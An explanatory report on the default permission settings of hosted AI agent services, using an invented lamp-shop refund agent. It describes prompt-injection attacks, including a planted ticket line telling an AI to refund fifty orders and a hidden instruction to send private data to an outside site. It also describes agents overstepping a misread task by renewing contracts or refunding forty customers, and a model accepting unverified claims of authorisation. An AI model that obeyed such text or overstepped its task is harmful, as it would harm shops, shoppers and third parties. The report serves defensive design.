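# Safe default permissions in hosted AI agent services: what platform operators owe their customers

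## Hosted agents, tenants and permission settings

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a database, sending a message or running a program. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. A hosted agent runs on the servers of the company that offers it, called the platform operator or provider, and other organisations rent it. Each of these organisations has its own isolated account, called a tenant. Permission settings determine which tools the agent can call within a tenant, which files and networks it can reach, and which actions need a person's consent.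 The provider chooses the default for each setting, which is the value it has before a customer changes it.

Customers have only recently been able to rent a whole agent. When Anthropic opened its Claude models to outside developers in 2023, the service took in text and returned text, and customers who wanted an agent had to write the rest. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) traces how that became a service in which the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs everything underneath. Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, used it to put agents into sales, marketing and finance, each within about a week. The service described in OpenAI's *Agents API* has nearly the same parts under the same names, so one example will cover both.

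### From configuration to refund

Suppose an online lamp shop wants an agent for its support desk. The agent should read tickets (messages from shoppers), work out what the shop owes, and pay refunds. The shop is the tenant, and one of its developers sets up the agent.

The developer begins with a configuration that names a model (a trained network that reads and produces text), gives it written instructions and lists its tools. Some tools come with the service; Anthropic's *Tools* lists ones that run shell commands, read and edit files, and search the web. The ticket system is another company's product, so the agent reaches it through an MCP server. This is a program that offers a service's functions through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. For refunds, the developer writes a custom tool that the model can request but only the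 shop's own software can run.

The developer next needs an execution environment, the computer on which the agent's code runs. This is usually a sandbox, an isolated machine with chosen software and network access. The developer also needs credentials, the secret tokens that the ticket system uses to verify that a request comes from the shop, and stores them in a vault that the provider keeps separate from the sandbox.

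A support clerk now asks the agent to deal with a ticket, and the shop's application opens a session, which is one running instance of the agent. The harness is the software that runs the agent's loop. It sends the model the instructions, the tool list and everything that has happened so far, then reads the output. The model can act only by requesting a tool. When it does, the harness routes the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

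In this ticket, a shopper writes that two of three discounted lamps arrived broken. The model's first output is a request to read the ticket. A proxy takes the token from the vault, calls the MCP server and returns the text. The model then writes a few lines of code to split the discount across the three lamps, and the sandbox runs the code, which returns $84. The model's next output is a refund request with an order number and that amount. The harness passes the request to the shop's application, which instructs the payment company and returns the result. Finally, the model drafts a reply, the MCP server posts it in the ticket, and the session goes idle.

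A permission setting can apply at any of these handovers. The developer can remove a tool, let its calls run immediately, or hold each call until somebody approves it. Settings can also limit which parts of a tool an agent can use. In an example configuration from OpenAI, an agent that looks for bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub gets two functions of GitHub's MCP server, one to search reports and one to read them, and a credential that works only with that server. Code in the sandbox is subject to two separate lists of hosts, one for where the sandbox may connect and one for where the proxy will supply the secret. The lamp shop could similarly give its agent the functions that read tickets and post replies, but not those that delete or export tickets.

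The vault protects credentials from theft, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access they provide. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to steal a token, and could then use it to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic then moved the tokens where the sandbox couldn't reach them. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* applies the same principle to secrets that programs in the sandbox need. The programs see only a placeholder, and the real value replaces it as the request leaves the sandbox. But an agent that can call the ticket system can still call it for a bad reason, and the proxy will supply the token.

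### Who is involved, and whose machines

A tenant administrator often manages the whole account, in a role between the provider and the developer. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes one form of the job, in which the administrator authorises a connection once and employees inherit access through their existing groups and roles. An administrator at the lamp shop might give everyone on the support desk access to the ticket system but limit the payment system to finance, regardless of what an individual developer wants.

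The clerk is the end user, the person whose requests the agent carries out. Third parties configured nothing and may not know that an agent is involved. They include the payment company, the maker of the ticket system, and shoppers, whose addresses and complaints pass through the model. The agent could harm shoppers, and it also reads text that they write.

The shop could instead run the agent on its own machines. It would then rent only the model, write or install a harness, supply the sandbox and look after the credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls this an enterprise-managed agent, as opposed to a platform-managed one, and notes that a harness does not provide isolation by itself, so the environment around it has to. In a mixed arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Architecture*, OpenAI runs the harness while the commands run on a machine the customer chooses,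 which may be a laptop.

A shop that builds its own agent starts with whatever permission settings its engineers wrote or installed, and the model's provider may never learn which tools the agent has. If the shop rents a hosted agent instead, it starts with settings that the provider chose for thousands of tenants without knowing each one's business. The shop and the provider share responsibility for the consequences of those settings, but how to divide it is disputed.

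### Prompt injection and the misread task

An agent can do damage using only the access it has been given. The lamp shop's session used only access that the developer had granted, and a harmful session could use the same access. Such damage can happen in two main ways.

One is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The injection is direct when the attacker types into the system and indirect when the instructions are in a web page, a document or, here, a ticket. Suppose a shopper's message ends with a line telling any AI system that reads it to refund the last fifty orders. A clerk would ignore that line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions and may follow it.

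Prompt injection has proved hard to stop because a language model doesn't keep instructions separate from data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers largely ended that attack with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database never executes what a visitor types. Because a language model has no such safeguard, he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that outsiders can always hope to mislead, and thinks a complete fix may never come.

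Models have nevertheless become much harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had advantages that a dishonest shopper would lack, since they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they wanted. The organisers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But to count, an attack generally had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and the harmful action had to resemble the agent's ordinary work. For instance, an agent sorting email marked a message about a contract deadline as read. A wrongful refund would similarly resemble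 a refund agent's ordinary work.

By July 2026 the best figures were lower still. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark on which an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The risk of prompt injection therefore depends heavily on the model the developer picks. But a support desk is a bad place to rely on even the lower number, because anyone can open tickets for free and an attacker can try more than 15 times. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, grants that training against these attacks works but still advises against deploying an agent where one success could do irreversible damage (Willison, 2026).

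An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by misreading its task. OpenAI's guide for enterprises describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent renews it to keep the invoices moving, because the vendor is approved and the sum is within the limit, and so commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked first, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules didn't cover the case. At the lamp shop, a clerk might ask the agent to "sort out" forty complaints about a late delivery, meaning that it should apologise, and the agent might refund all forty customers instead.

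Some failures fall between the two. For example, a shopper might politely but falsely write that a manager has already approved a full refund. This is the kind of lie support desks hear every day, not really a hidden instruction, and the agent has to judge whether to believe it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's own safety report for those models, notes that resistance to indirect injection had improved, but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak in such cases, accepting claims of authorisation it could not verify.

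### Reach and blast radius

When an agent goes wrong, for whatever reason, the amount of harm depends on its access. The Frontier Model Forum compares the same injection in two agents. It achieves little in a tightly sandboxed agent with few tools, but in an agent with wide access to files and stored credentials it could send data out or make unauthorized changes to systems. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine giving the attacker the tools directly and ask what the worst result would be.

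An agent's reach, which OpenAI calls its reachable surface, is all the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send data to. Its blast radius is the harm it can still do after all enforced limits are applied. Something other than the model has to enforce those limits, because a prompt injection can override an instruction such as "never refund more than $100". A $100 limit built into the refund tool applies no matter how confused the model becomes.

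The lamp shop's agent might go live with either of these sets of permissions. The figures are invented.

| | Broad settings | Narrow settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Read, change, delete and export any ticket | Read the ticket in hand and reply to it |
| Refunds | Any amount, to any account | Up to $100, to the card that paid; a clerk approves larger sums and any refund after the twentieth in a day |
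| Code | Sandbox with open internet access | Sandbox with no internet access |
| Worst result before a person steps in | The whole ticket archive reaches a stranger, and refunds continue until somebody notices | $2,000 in wrong refunds in a day |

The cap on the number of refunds matters as much as the cap on their size. With only the $100 limit, an agent that worked through 600 tickets overnight could pay out $60,000 in sums that each looked routine. OpenAI's guide calls the quantity in the bottom row the maximum completed effect, meaning the most consequential thing the agent can bring about before another independent decision is required.

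Data losses are harder for the shop to deal with than financial losses, which it can count and sometimes recover. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent sends, but the agent can still read sensitive records and might leak them through other routes it is permitted to use. Security practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta" when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. A support agent's job almost always requires all three.

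*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis, in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant's access to the database bypasses the rules that normally restrict who sees which rows, and the tickets contain whatever outsiders chose to write. Supabase, the database company, replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* that no customer had reported a leak by this route and that the weakness comes from how language models use tools, whatever the protocol. That is fair, and the company's advice includes least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. A similar attack on Atlassian's ticket software, which Willison summarises in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, carried data out through the attacker's own ticket, so cutting off the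 sandbox's internet access would not have stopped it. The narrow settings protect the lamp shop because the agent, while answering a shopper, can read only what that shopper has already written.

With narrow settings, the lamp shop's agent can't look up a shopper's earlier complaints or check a parcel's progress on the courier's website, and a clerk has to deal with every broken chandelier. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable, and OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. On a hosted service, the provider chooses the agent's initial settings.

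Some argue that providers should ship agents with restrictive permissions and make developers loosen them, so that no agent has dangerous access merely because nobody thought about it. Others argue that providers should ship agents with broad permissions and leave developers to restrict them, because only developers know what their agents are for.

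## What makes a default safe

Both sides are arguing about settings the customer never chose. If the lamp shop's developer connects the ticket system and never opens the page that controls the sandbox's internet access, the sandbox gets the provider's default level of access. A developer who opens the page, reads the options and keeps the same value has made a choice, even though the agent behaves the same.

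### Defaults, ceilings, mandates and advice

Anyone who can edit a setting can replace its default. A ceiling is a limit that people lower down can't exceed. If the shop's administrator sets a ceiling of five websites, the developer can pick two of them but can't add a sixth. If the same five websites are a default, the developer can add as many as they like. A mandate is a value that the provider or a law has fixed, so nobody in the tenant can change it. Anthropic's decision to keep stored tokens out of the sandbox is an example.

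Contract law distinguishes mandatory rules, which apply whatever the parties write, from default rules, which apply only if the parties don't agree otherwise. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) argues that scholars had neglected the conditions for leaving a default, which he calls "altering rules." He gives two examples from software. Windows generally required two clicks to delete a file, one to ask and one to confirm. Outlook, Microsoft's email program, also required a second click before it opened an attachment, but users could untick a box and never see the question again, so its cautious default was much easier to abandon for good. Ayres calls a default sticky when rule-makers deliberately make it difficult to leave, and he places it between an ordinary default and a mandate. On an agent platform, a restriction that a developer can lift by changing one word in a configuration file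 is weaker than one that only an administrator can lift.

Recommendations and warnings don't change what an agent can do. AgentCore is a hosted service for agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, AWS recommends that customers write their own policy with only the permissions their application requires, and warns them to use broad deployment permissions only for development and testing. The advice is good, but it doesn't help a developer who never reads the page, and a provider that ships open access has set an open default even if it recommends restricting that access.

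### How the limits combine

Several people can limit the same agent, and an action should go ahead only if it falls within all of their limits. In the notation of sets:

effective permission = provider limit ∩ tenant ceiling ∩ agent configuration ∩ session grant

Each term is a set of actions, and their intersection (∩) contains only the actions that appear in every set. The provider limit is whatever the service allows any customer's agent to do. The administrator sets the tenant ceiling, the developer sets the agent configuration, and the application that starts a run sets the session grant.

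At the lamp shop, the four sets might look like this for the ticket system.

| Set | The shop's choice | What fills it when nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider limit | None to make | Every function of any server the customer connects |
| Tenant ceiling | No deleting or exporting | No ceiling, so everything the provider allows |
| Agent configuration | Read, reply and export | Either every function of the connected server or none, depending on the provider |
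| Session grant | Only the ticket the clerk has opened | Everything in the agent configuration |

With the shop's choices, the agent can read one ticket and reply to it. The developer wanted the agent to export data for a monthly report, but the administrator's set of permissions doesn't include exports, so the agent can't make them.

If nobody has chosen anything, the result depends on what a blank means. A blank limit usually means no limit, so its set contains everything and doesn't change the result. A blank grant usually means no access, so its set is empty and the agent can do nothing. In the table, the provider limit, the blank ceiling and the blank session grant remove nothing, so the effective permission is whatever the agent configuration contains by default. On one platform, that let the agent export the whole ticket archive. On another, the agent couldn't read any tickets until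 the developer listed that function.

An agent can do only what every layer of permissions allows, so one narrow default is enough to restrict it. The layer where that default is set determines who has to widen it. For example, if the provider started every tenant with a ceiling that excluded exports, the developer could not enable exports without the administrator also raising the ceiling.

AWS has long used this rule for access to its cloud. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, adding a permissions boundary, which sets the maximum permissions for one user or role, may reduce what that user or role can do, and removing the boundary may increase it. The policies that a program can attach to a temporary session work the same way. For agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends combining guardrails for the whole organisation, a boundary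 on each agent's role, a role that starts with no permissions, and credentials that cover one task and expire after 15 to 60 minutes. When an agent acts for a user, that user's permissions can limit it further.

Real systems don't always follow the formula. In AWS, a permission attached to either the user or the resource, such as a storage folder, is enough to allow an action. AWS notes that for some types of user, a permission attached to the resource can even allow an action that a permissions boundary or session policy leaves out. An explicit denial is more dependable because it overrides any grant.

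Docker's *Permissions* describes a similar arrangement in the company's tool for running agents. The tool merges the user's list of allowed actions with the list written by the agent's author, and a denial on either list blocks the action. A user who runs somebody else's agent may therefore take on permissions they never chose. The tool also checks the "allow" list before the "ask" list, so a broad rule that allows every shell command overrides a narrower one that requires approval for some of them. Customers can use the formula to predict the result only if they know which of their settings are limits and which are grants.

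### Fail-safe defaults and loosening guides

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this among eight design principles for protecting stored data and credits it to E. Glaser in 1965. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) still presented the paper's original pages to computer security students.

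The paper gives two reasons for refusing access by default. In a large system, the designers will not have thought properly about every object, and refusal is safer for the ones they missed. Mistakes are also easier to notice. If the lamp shop's developer forgets to permit replies, the first ticket fails and a clerk complains within the hour, whereas if the developer forgets to forbid exports, the agent works perfectly and nobody notices until the archive has been exported.

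The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on how careful the developer is. But it works only if somebody responds to a refusal by granting just the missing permission. A closed default makes the omission visible, but a developer with a broken support desk may fix it by granting everything. According to AWS, a common mistake with agents is to widen permissions after each access error without checking whether the agent needed the access, and then never revoke them.

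Least privilege, another of the eight principles, is easy to confuse with fail-safe defaults. Fail-safe defaults govern the access an agent starts with, while least privilege also limits the access it is given later, mainly to reduce the damage from an accident or error. An agent that starts with no access but receives full access the same day satisfies fail-safe defaults and violates least privilege.

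In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad applied similar reasoning to software companies. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which explicitly includes makers of AI systems, criticises hardening guides, the instructions customers follow to make a product safe after buying it. These guides can be hard to find, and they can show attackers which features are insecure. Some require customers to write software, and others assume that the reader already understands how attackers work. CISA doubts that millions of customers, many of them short-staffed, can each do this work, and would rather a few manufacturers did it once.

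The alternative to a hardening guide is a loosening guide. The product arrives with safe settings, and the guide explains which ones a customer might relax and what risk each change brings. For the lamp shop, an entry might read: "To let the agent track parcels, add the courier's website. The agent could then send ticket text to that website." With a hardening guide, the product stays exposed until someone reads the guide and acts on it. A customer who hasn't read the loosening guide has a limited product, and those limits are a reason to look for the guide.

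CISA goes further and would prefer to replace many settings with a built-in safest value, since every setting is one more thing for a customer to understand. That works for encryption, where hardly anyone benefits from a weaker version. It works less well for an agent's tools, because the lamp shop's agent has to pay refunds and a law firm's research agent should never pay anybody.

CISA defines "secure by default" as resilience against common methods of attack, out of the box and at no extra charge. Agents need a broader definition because they can also cause harm by mistake, such as by refunding forty customers after misreading "sort out". A default is safe if an agent left on its default settings can do only limited harm, whether someone misleads it or it makes a mistake. Something other than the model must enforce that limit, and exceeding it must require a deliberate act by a person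 with the authority to accept the risk.

What counts as "limited" is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable test is whether a typical customer could absorb or undo the worst result without having agreed to it in advance. A clumsy draft reply would pass this test, but a leaked ticket archive would not. The definition doesn't require an agent to be harmless, since an operator could easily achieve that by giving it no tools.

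### What a default can restrict

The provider has to choose defaults for at least eight settings. The right-hand column gives a cautious default for each at the lamp shop.

| Setting | What it controls | Cautious starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Tools enabled | Which functions the agent can request | None until the developer lists them |
| Approval | Which actions wait for a person | Replies and refunds wait for a clerk |
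| Outbound network | Where the sandbox can connect | Nowhere |
| Credential scope | What a stored token allows, and for how long | Reading tickets, for one hour |
| Data reach | Which records the agent can see | The ticket in hand |
| Discoverability | Whether other agents can find and call this one | Hidden from them |
| Logging | What record remains of each action | Every tool call, switched on from the start |
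| Reversibility | Whether people can undo an action | Deleted tickets stay recoverable for 30 days |

Discoverability matters when a tenant has several agents. If the shop's marketing agent can call its support agent, it can indirectly reach tickets even though nobody gave it access to them.

Logging is the only setting in the list for which the cautious default is "on". It prevents nothing by itself, but without it the shop might never learn which customers received a wrongful refund. CISA asks manufacturers to supply good audit logs without extra charge or configuration.

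A strict setting can partly make up for a loose one. Because the lethal trifecta needs all three of its parts, an agent that sees no private data can have an open network connection without much danger. Whether a default is safe therefore depends on the combination of settings, and a provider that tightens one and leaves the rest open may make the agent very little safer.

### Confining, asking and screening

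Confining an agent means putting some things out of its reach, for example with a sandbox that has no internet access or a token that can only read. These restrictions hold whatever the agent is trying to do, even if someone has misled it. Lecture slides from UT Austin on agent permissions note that the operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, rather than good intentions. The enforcement mechanism has to be outside the agent's control. Docker warns that its own client-side permission rules help prevent accidents but are not a security boundary for an agent the user doesn't trust, and it directs users to a sandbox in that case.

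Confinement can't prevent misuse of whatever an agent can still access. An agent allowed to refund $80 can refund it to the wrong shopper. Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" in a stricter sense, to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. A support agent can't meet that standard because its job is to read private records and write to outsiders.

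Asking means that the agent stops until a person allows or denies the action. An early version of this is the "prescript" in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that somebody has a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. A person can catch errors that a fixed limit can't. If the agent proposes a $40 refund, the limit would allow it, but the clerk knows that "sort out" meant "apologise". This works only if the prompt shows what will happen in terms the person understands, and the person is still reading. A clerk can't judge a long shell command, and people tire of prompts, an effect researchers have since measured. An agent that works overnight also has nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a session that needs approval waits for it indefinitely.

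Automatic screening gives the decision to a program, which in the simplest case matches patterns. Docker's tool applies the label "safe" to a command that lists files, "destructive" to one that erases a folder, and "unknown" to any it doesn't recognise. In a mode for unattended agents, it runs the safe commands and refuses the rest without asking, unless a custom rule makes an exception.

Anthropic offers a permission setting that takes context into account. Its server looks at the requested tool, the input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for, then runs the call, denies it, or passes it to a person when it can't decide. The customer's software can't override a denial. The server also ignores intent expressed in web pages or tool results, so a line hidden in a ticket the agent fetches doesn't count as a request.

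The lamp shop could easily lose that protection. If its application copied each shopper's message into the channel meant for the user, the server would treat the shopper's wishes as the shop's own and might allow a call that it would otherwise deny. Anthropic warns about this and advises requiring approval for any tool that someone in the shopper's position shouldn't be able to run unreviewed. Screening can keep up with thousands of calls an hour, which no clerk could, but it relies on a judgement about each call and will sometimes allow a bad call or block a good one. It can reduce the number of bad actions that get through, but only confinement puts a fixed limit on what those actions can reach.

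None of Anthropic's permission policies apply to custom tools such as the lamp shop's refund tool, so the shop has to write the $100 limit itself, however strict the provider's defaults are.

### Four hard cases

**Broad permissions in an isolated sandbox.** A default that lets an agent run any command without asking is broad, but it is safe by the definition above if the machine has no internet connection, no credentials and only a copy of last month's sales figures. The worst result is a ruined copy. The isolation has to cover everything the agent can do, not only the code it runs. In the service described earlier, calls to the ticket system pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, so connecting that system would give the agent a way out even if the sandbox stayed offline. The agent's output can also cause harm after it leaves the sandbox, for example if the agent writes a discount calculator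 and the shop installs it on its website without checking it.

Docker offers a strict mode that prompts for approval of every call, even read-only ones, unless the user has written a rule to allow it. This is probably the safest setting available for an agent that makes three payments a week. But a support agent that makes five calls per ticket and handles forty tickets a day would produce 200 prompts a day. If the clerk reviewing them starts approving them by reflex, the agent can in effect do everything its tools allow. Ayres describes a similar trade-off for confirmation boxes in ordinary software, where designers accept some extra effort in return for fewer mistakes. Approving prompts without reading them still takes effort but no longer prevents mistakes.

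The approver's authority also matters, because a clerk who is allowed to answer shoppers might not be allowed to approve an export of the customer list. Asking for approval of every action is therefore a safe default only when the prompts are rare enough to read, go to the right person, or apply to tools that are already limited in what they can do.

A connected server can add tools after a developer has approved it. For example, a developer might review a ticket system's MCP server in January, find functions for reading and replying, and allow the whole server. If the ticket company adds a function in March that deletes tickets in bulk, the agent can then delete the archive, even though the developer has changed nothing. Anthropic makes tools from connected servers wait for approval by default for this reason, but a developer who sets the whole server to run automatically loses that protection.

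Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, covers this problem. It requires a check on every access and scepticism about any scheme that reuses the result of an earlier check, because that result may no longer be correct. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts complete mediation among the principles that failed to thrive, whereas least privilege became standard practice.

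An agent's default permissions must also cover tools that didn't exist when someone chose the settings, because nobody has made a choice about them. The cleanest way to do this is to keep a list of approved functions and leave anything new switched off until a person adds it. That list would still miss a function that keeps its name but changes what it does, so a careful platform would also ask for a new review when a tool's description changes.

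A platform whose roles start with no permissions, as the fail-safe principle requires, can still be unsafe by default if its quick-start script grants broad ones. Most developers never see the empty role, because they begin by running a setup command from the tutorial. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* describes such a command in its starter toolkit for AgentCore. If the developer doesn't name a role for the agent, the toolkit creates one with all the permissions the agent needs to run. The document covers narrowing those permissions later, among the steps for moving to production. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that these automatic roles gave access across the customer's whole account, including to its other agents. AWS responded that nobody should use them in production and added a warning to its documentation.

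AWS has since recommended a newer tool for new projects, and it points out that no single least-privilege deployment policy could fit every project. That is true of the finished product, which may need access the provider can't foresee, but the agent's own role is still broader than it needs to be. The toolkit's general policy lets an agent fetch software packages from every repository in the account, while AWS's narrower example for production limits this to the agent's own repository. The toolkit could have set the same limit, since it creates that repository itself.

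Default permissions are those a developer gets by following the ordinary setup process, including any roles a setup script creates. A developer who runs the script hasn't chosen these permissions any more than one who never opens the settings page. Under the loosening model, the script would create a narrow role and, when the agent was refused an action, show the developer which permission was missing and what granting it would expose.

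## The defaults that providers ship

Suppose the lamp shop's developer sets up the support agent on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, and leaves every optional setting blank. The agent needs approval to read a ticket, but it can then send the text to almost any website without approval. This behavior results from the combination of Anthropic's separate defaults for built-in tools, connected servers and the sandbox's network, as documented in late November 2026.

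### Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic's service has eight built-in tools, which run shell commands, work with files, search the web and fetch web pages. All eight are on by default when a developer includes the set. A developer who wants fewer can turn off individual tools, or start with everything off and turn on only the ones the agent needs.

Each tool also has a permission policy, which could take three values in Anthropic's documentation on 20 November 2026. Under `always_allow`, every call runs at once. Under `always_ask`, the session pauses until someone allows or denies the call. Under `auto`, Anthropic's server screens each call as described earlier. Built-in tools start on `always_allow`, and tools from MCP servers start on `always_ask`. No tool starts on `auto`, so developers get the screening only if they select it.

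Anthropic says the MCP default is meant to stop functions that a server adds later from running without approval. But the default also requires approval for every call to existing functions. Developers can exempt a single function by name, though Anthropic's first example of changing the policy exempts a whole server.

Anthropic gives no reason for letting the built-in tools run without approval. It probably does so because most of them act inside an isolated sandbox, where a bad command usually ruins only temporary files, and because an agent that asked before opening each file would be of little use. That reasoning is sound as long as nothing can leave the sandbox, which depends on the network setting.

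The network has two modes. In limited mode, the sandbox can reach only the hosts on the customer's list, and an empty list means no hosts. In unrestricted mode, it can reach the whole internet apart from a general safety blocklist. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* recommends limited mode unless the agent must reach sites that the developer can't list in advance. It warns that in unrestricted mode the agent can post data and submit forms, anything in the sandbox can be sent out, and the pages the agent fetches can influence what it does. It adds that shell commands run without approval by default, so nothing pauses these requests.

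The setup guide doesn't specify which mode applies when the developer leaves the field out. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* lists the default in the last row of a table of machine specifications. On 24 November 2026, environments created through the API were unrestricted by default, while those created through Claude Studio, another route to the same service, were limited. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference in either document.

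For API users, the default is the opposite of the advice, so a developer who writes a configuration from scratch and forgets to set the network gets an open one. A developer who copies the examples may do better. In June 2026, Anthropic's sample environment for data analysis had an unrestricted network, but by November the sample of the same name used limited mode, which left the network mostly closed, with an exception for sites that supply software packages.

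Limited mode takes some work to configure. The list of allowed hosts also governs the web search and fetch tools, so an agent with an empty list can't look anything up. A session won't start if the agent uses an MCP server that the network settings don't permit. These failures are easy to diagnose because a refused request returns an error naming the blocked host, so the customer can see what to permit. The exception for software packages also opens GitHub, GitLab and other sites where anyone can create an account, which leaves a possible route for stolen data.

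*Inside Claude Managed Agents*, a report on the security company Pluto Security's test of the service, calls the default configuration "maximally permissive", citing the eight tools, the `always_allow` policy and the open network. That is fair for those three settings, although tools from connected servers start out more restricted. The testers also found that limited mode works. Code in the sandbox couldn't bypass it by changing its proxy settings, because the container had no other way to reach the internet. They also found six hosts that Anthropic adds to every customer's list of allowed hosts for its own infrastructure. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* treats these as expected and calls switching to limited mode the most effective security change a customer can make.

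Suppose the lamp shop keeps all these defaults, and a ticket contains a hidden instruction to copy the conversation to a stranger's website. A clerk approves the agent's request to read the ticket, since reading tickets is the clerk's job. The agent now holds private data and hostile text, and it can send the data out with a shell command, which needs no approval. If the network were closed, the command would fail, and the agent would have to send the data out through the ticket system, which requires another approval.

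Running sessions keep the configuration they started with, so a developer who changes the shell tool to `always_ask` after a scare also has to stop any sessions already under way. The developer can find out what those sessions did from Anthropic's event record, which needs no setup and shows whether the check allowed, paused or denied each tool call.

For its own cloud coding sessions, by contrast, Anthropic supplies a default list of permitted domains and lets an administrator choose the environment that everyone in the organisation starts with. A default list is therefore practical for an agent that needs the internet, at least when the provider knows roughly what the agent is for.

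### OpenAI's two interfaces for developers

OpenAI's older Responses API lets a customer's application request one response at a time and attach tools to the request. In the newer Agents API, OpenAI runs the whole agent, as Anthropic does in Managed Agents. OpenAI's two interfaces have nearly opposite defaults.

In the Responses API, as of 3 December 2026, OpenAI requests the developer's approval before sharing any data with a remote MCP server, and each approval covers one call. Developers can exempt particular functions or a whole server, but OpenAI suggests doing so only for servers they trust. The quick-start example exempts a whole server, which is reasonable there because, as OpenAI explains, that server offers only public documentation. But a developer who copies the example and changes the address to the shop's ticket system exempts that system too.

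The Responses API can also run shell commands in a container on OpenAI's machines. On 22 November 2026, these containers had no outbound network access by default. To allow access, an administrator lists the permitted domains for the whole organisation, and the developer then names the domains that a particular request needs. If the developer names one that isn't on the administrator's list, the request fails. The administrator's list therefore sets a firm limit on what developers can allow and, unusually, leaving it blank means no access rather than no limit. OpenAI warns administrators to list only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. This is hard to do for a coding agent, and OpenAI's own example includes GitHub, where an attacker could receive such data.

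According to OpenAI's documentation of 26 October 2026, a hosted sandbox in the Agents API can connect anywhere unless the developer restricts it or bases the session on a template, a saved configuration with its own network policy. A session can narrow its template's policy but can't broaden it, so a company can write one closed template for its teams. The template doesn't restrict sessions that don't use it. An MCP server that runs as a program inside the hosted sandbox works only with full network access, so agents that need one can't have a closed network. Even in OpenAI's sample task on the same page, which adds up three numbers in a file, the developer has to switch the network off explicitly.

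An agent may also call every function of a connected MCP server if the developer supplies no list of allowed functions, according to OpenAI's *Agents*, the technical reference for the interface. The 10 September 2026 copy of OpenAI's *MCP connections* covers that list and credential storage but has no approval setting. OpenAI documents that a session waits for the customer's application only when the application has to run one of its own functions or connect an environment.

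So if the lamp shop moved its agent from the Responses API to the Agents API without setting permissions in either, calls to the ticket system, which had all required approval, would now run without it. To require a clerk's approval for exports, the developer would have to leave the export function off the agent's list and write a separate function in the shop's own software that gets the clerk's approval first. This is feasible, but the developer has to know that the approval step is missing.

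Anthropic's service does similar work to OpenAI's Agents API, and it asks for approval by default before calls to connected servers. OpenAI might argue that the Agents API is for long tasks, which would stall if a person had to approve every call. A compromise would be to ask only about calls that change something, as OpenAI does in a product for office staff.

### Services with an administrator

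OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that employees can build in ChatGPT for repeated tasks. At launch, these agents were off by default for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them. OpenAI requires approval during each run for actions that write to connected apps, but the person who builds the agent can set some apps to "Never ask" or write a custom rule for particular actions. A clerk using the agent would see a prompt before it sent a reply, but this rule wouldn't require one each time it read a ticket.

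According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, administrators decide who may build agents, who may publish them, and who may publish them with shared connections. Publishing with shared connections deserves the extra control because everyone who runs the agent then acts through one account. A clerk without access to the payment system could still issue refunds through an agent that has it. OpenAI recommends using a service account, which doesn't belong to any individual, with only the access the agent needs.

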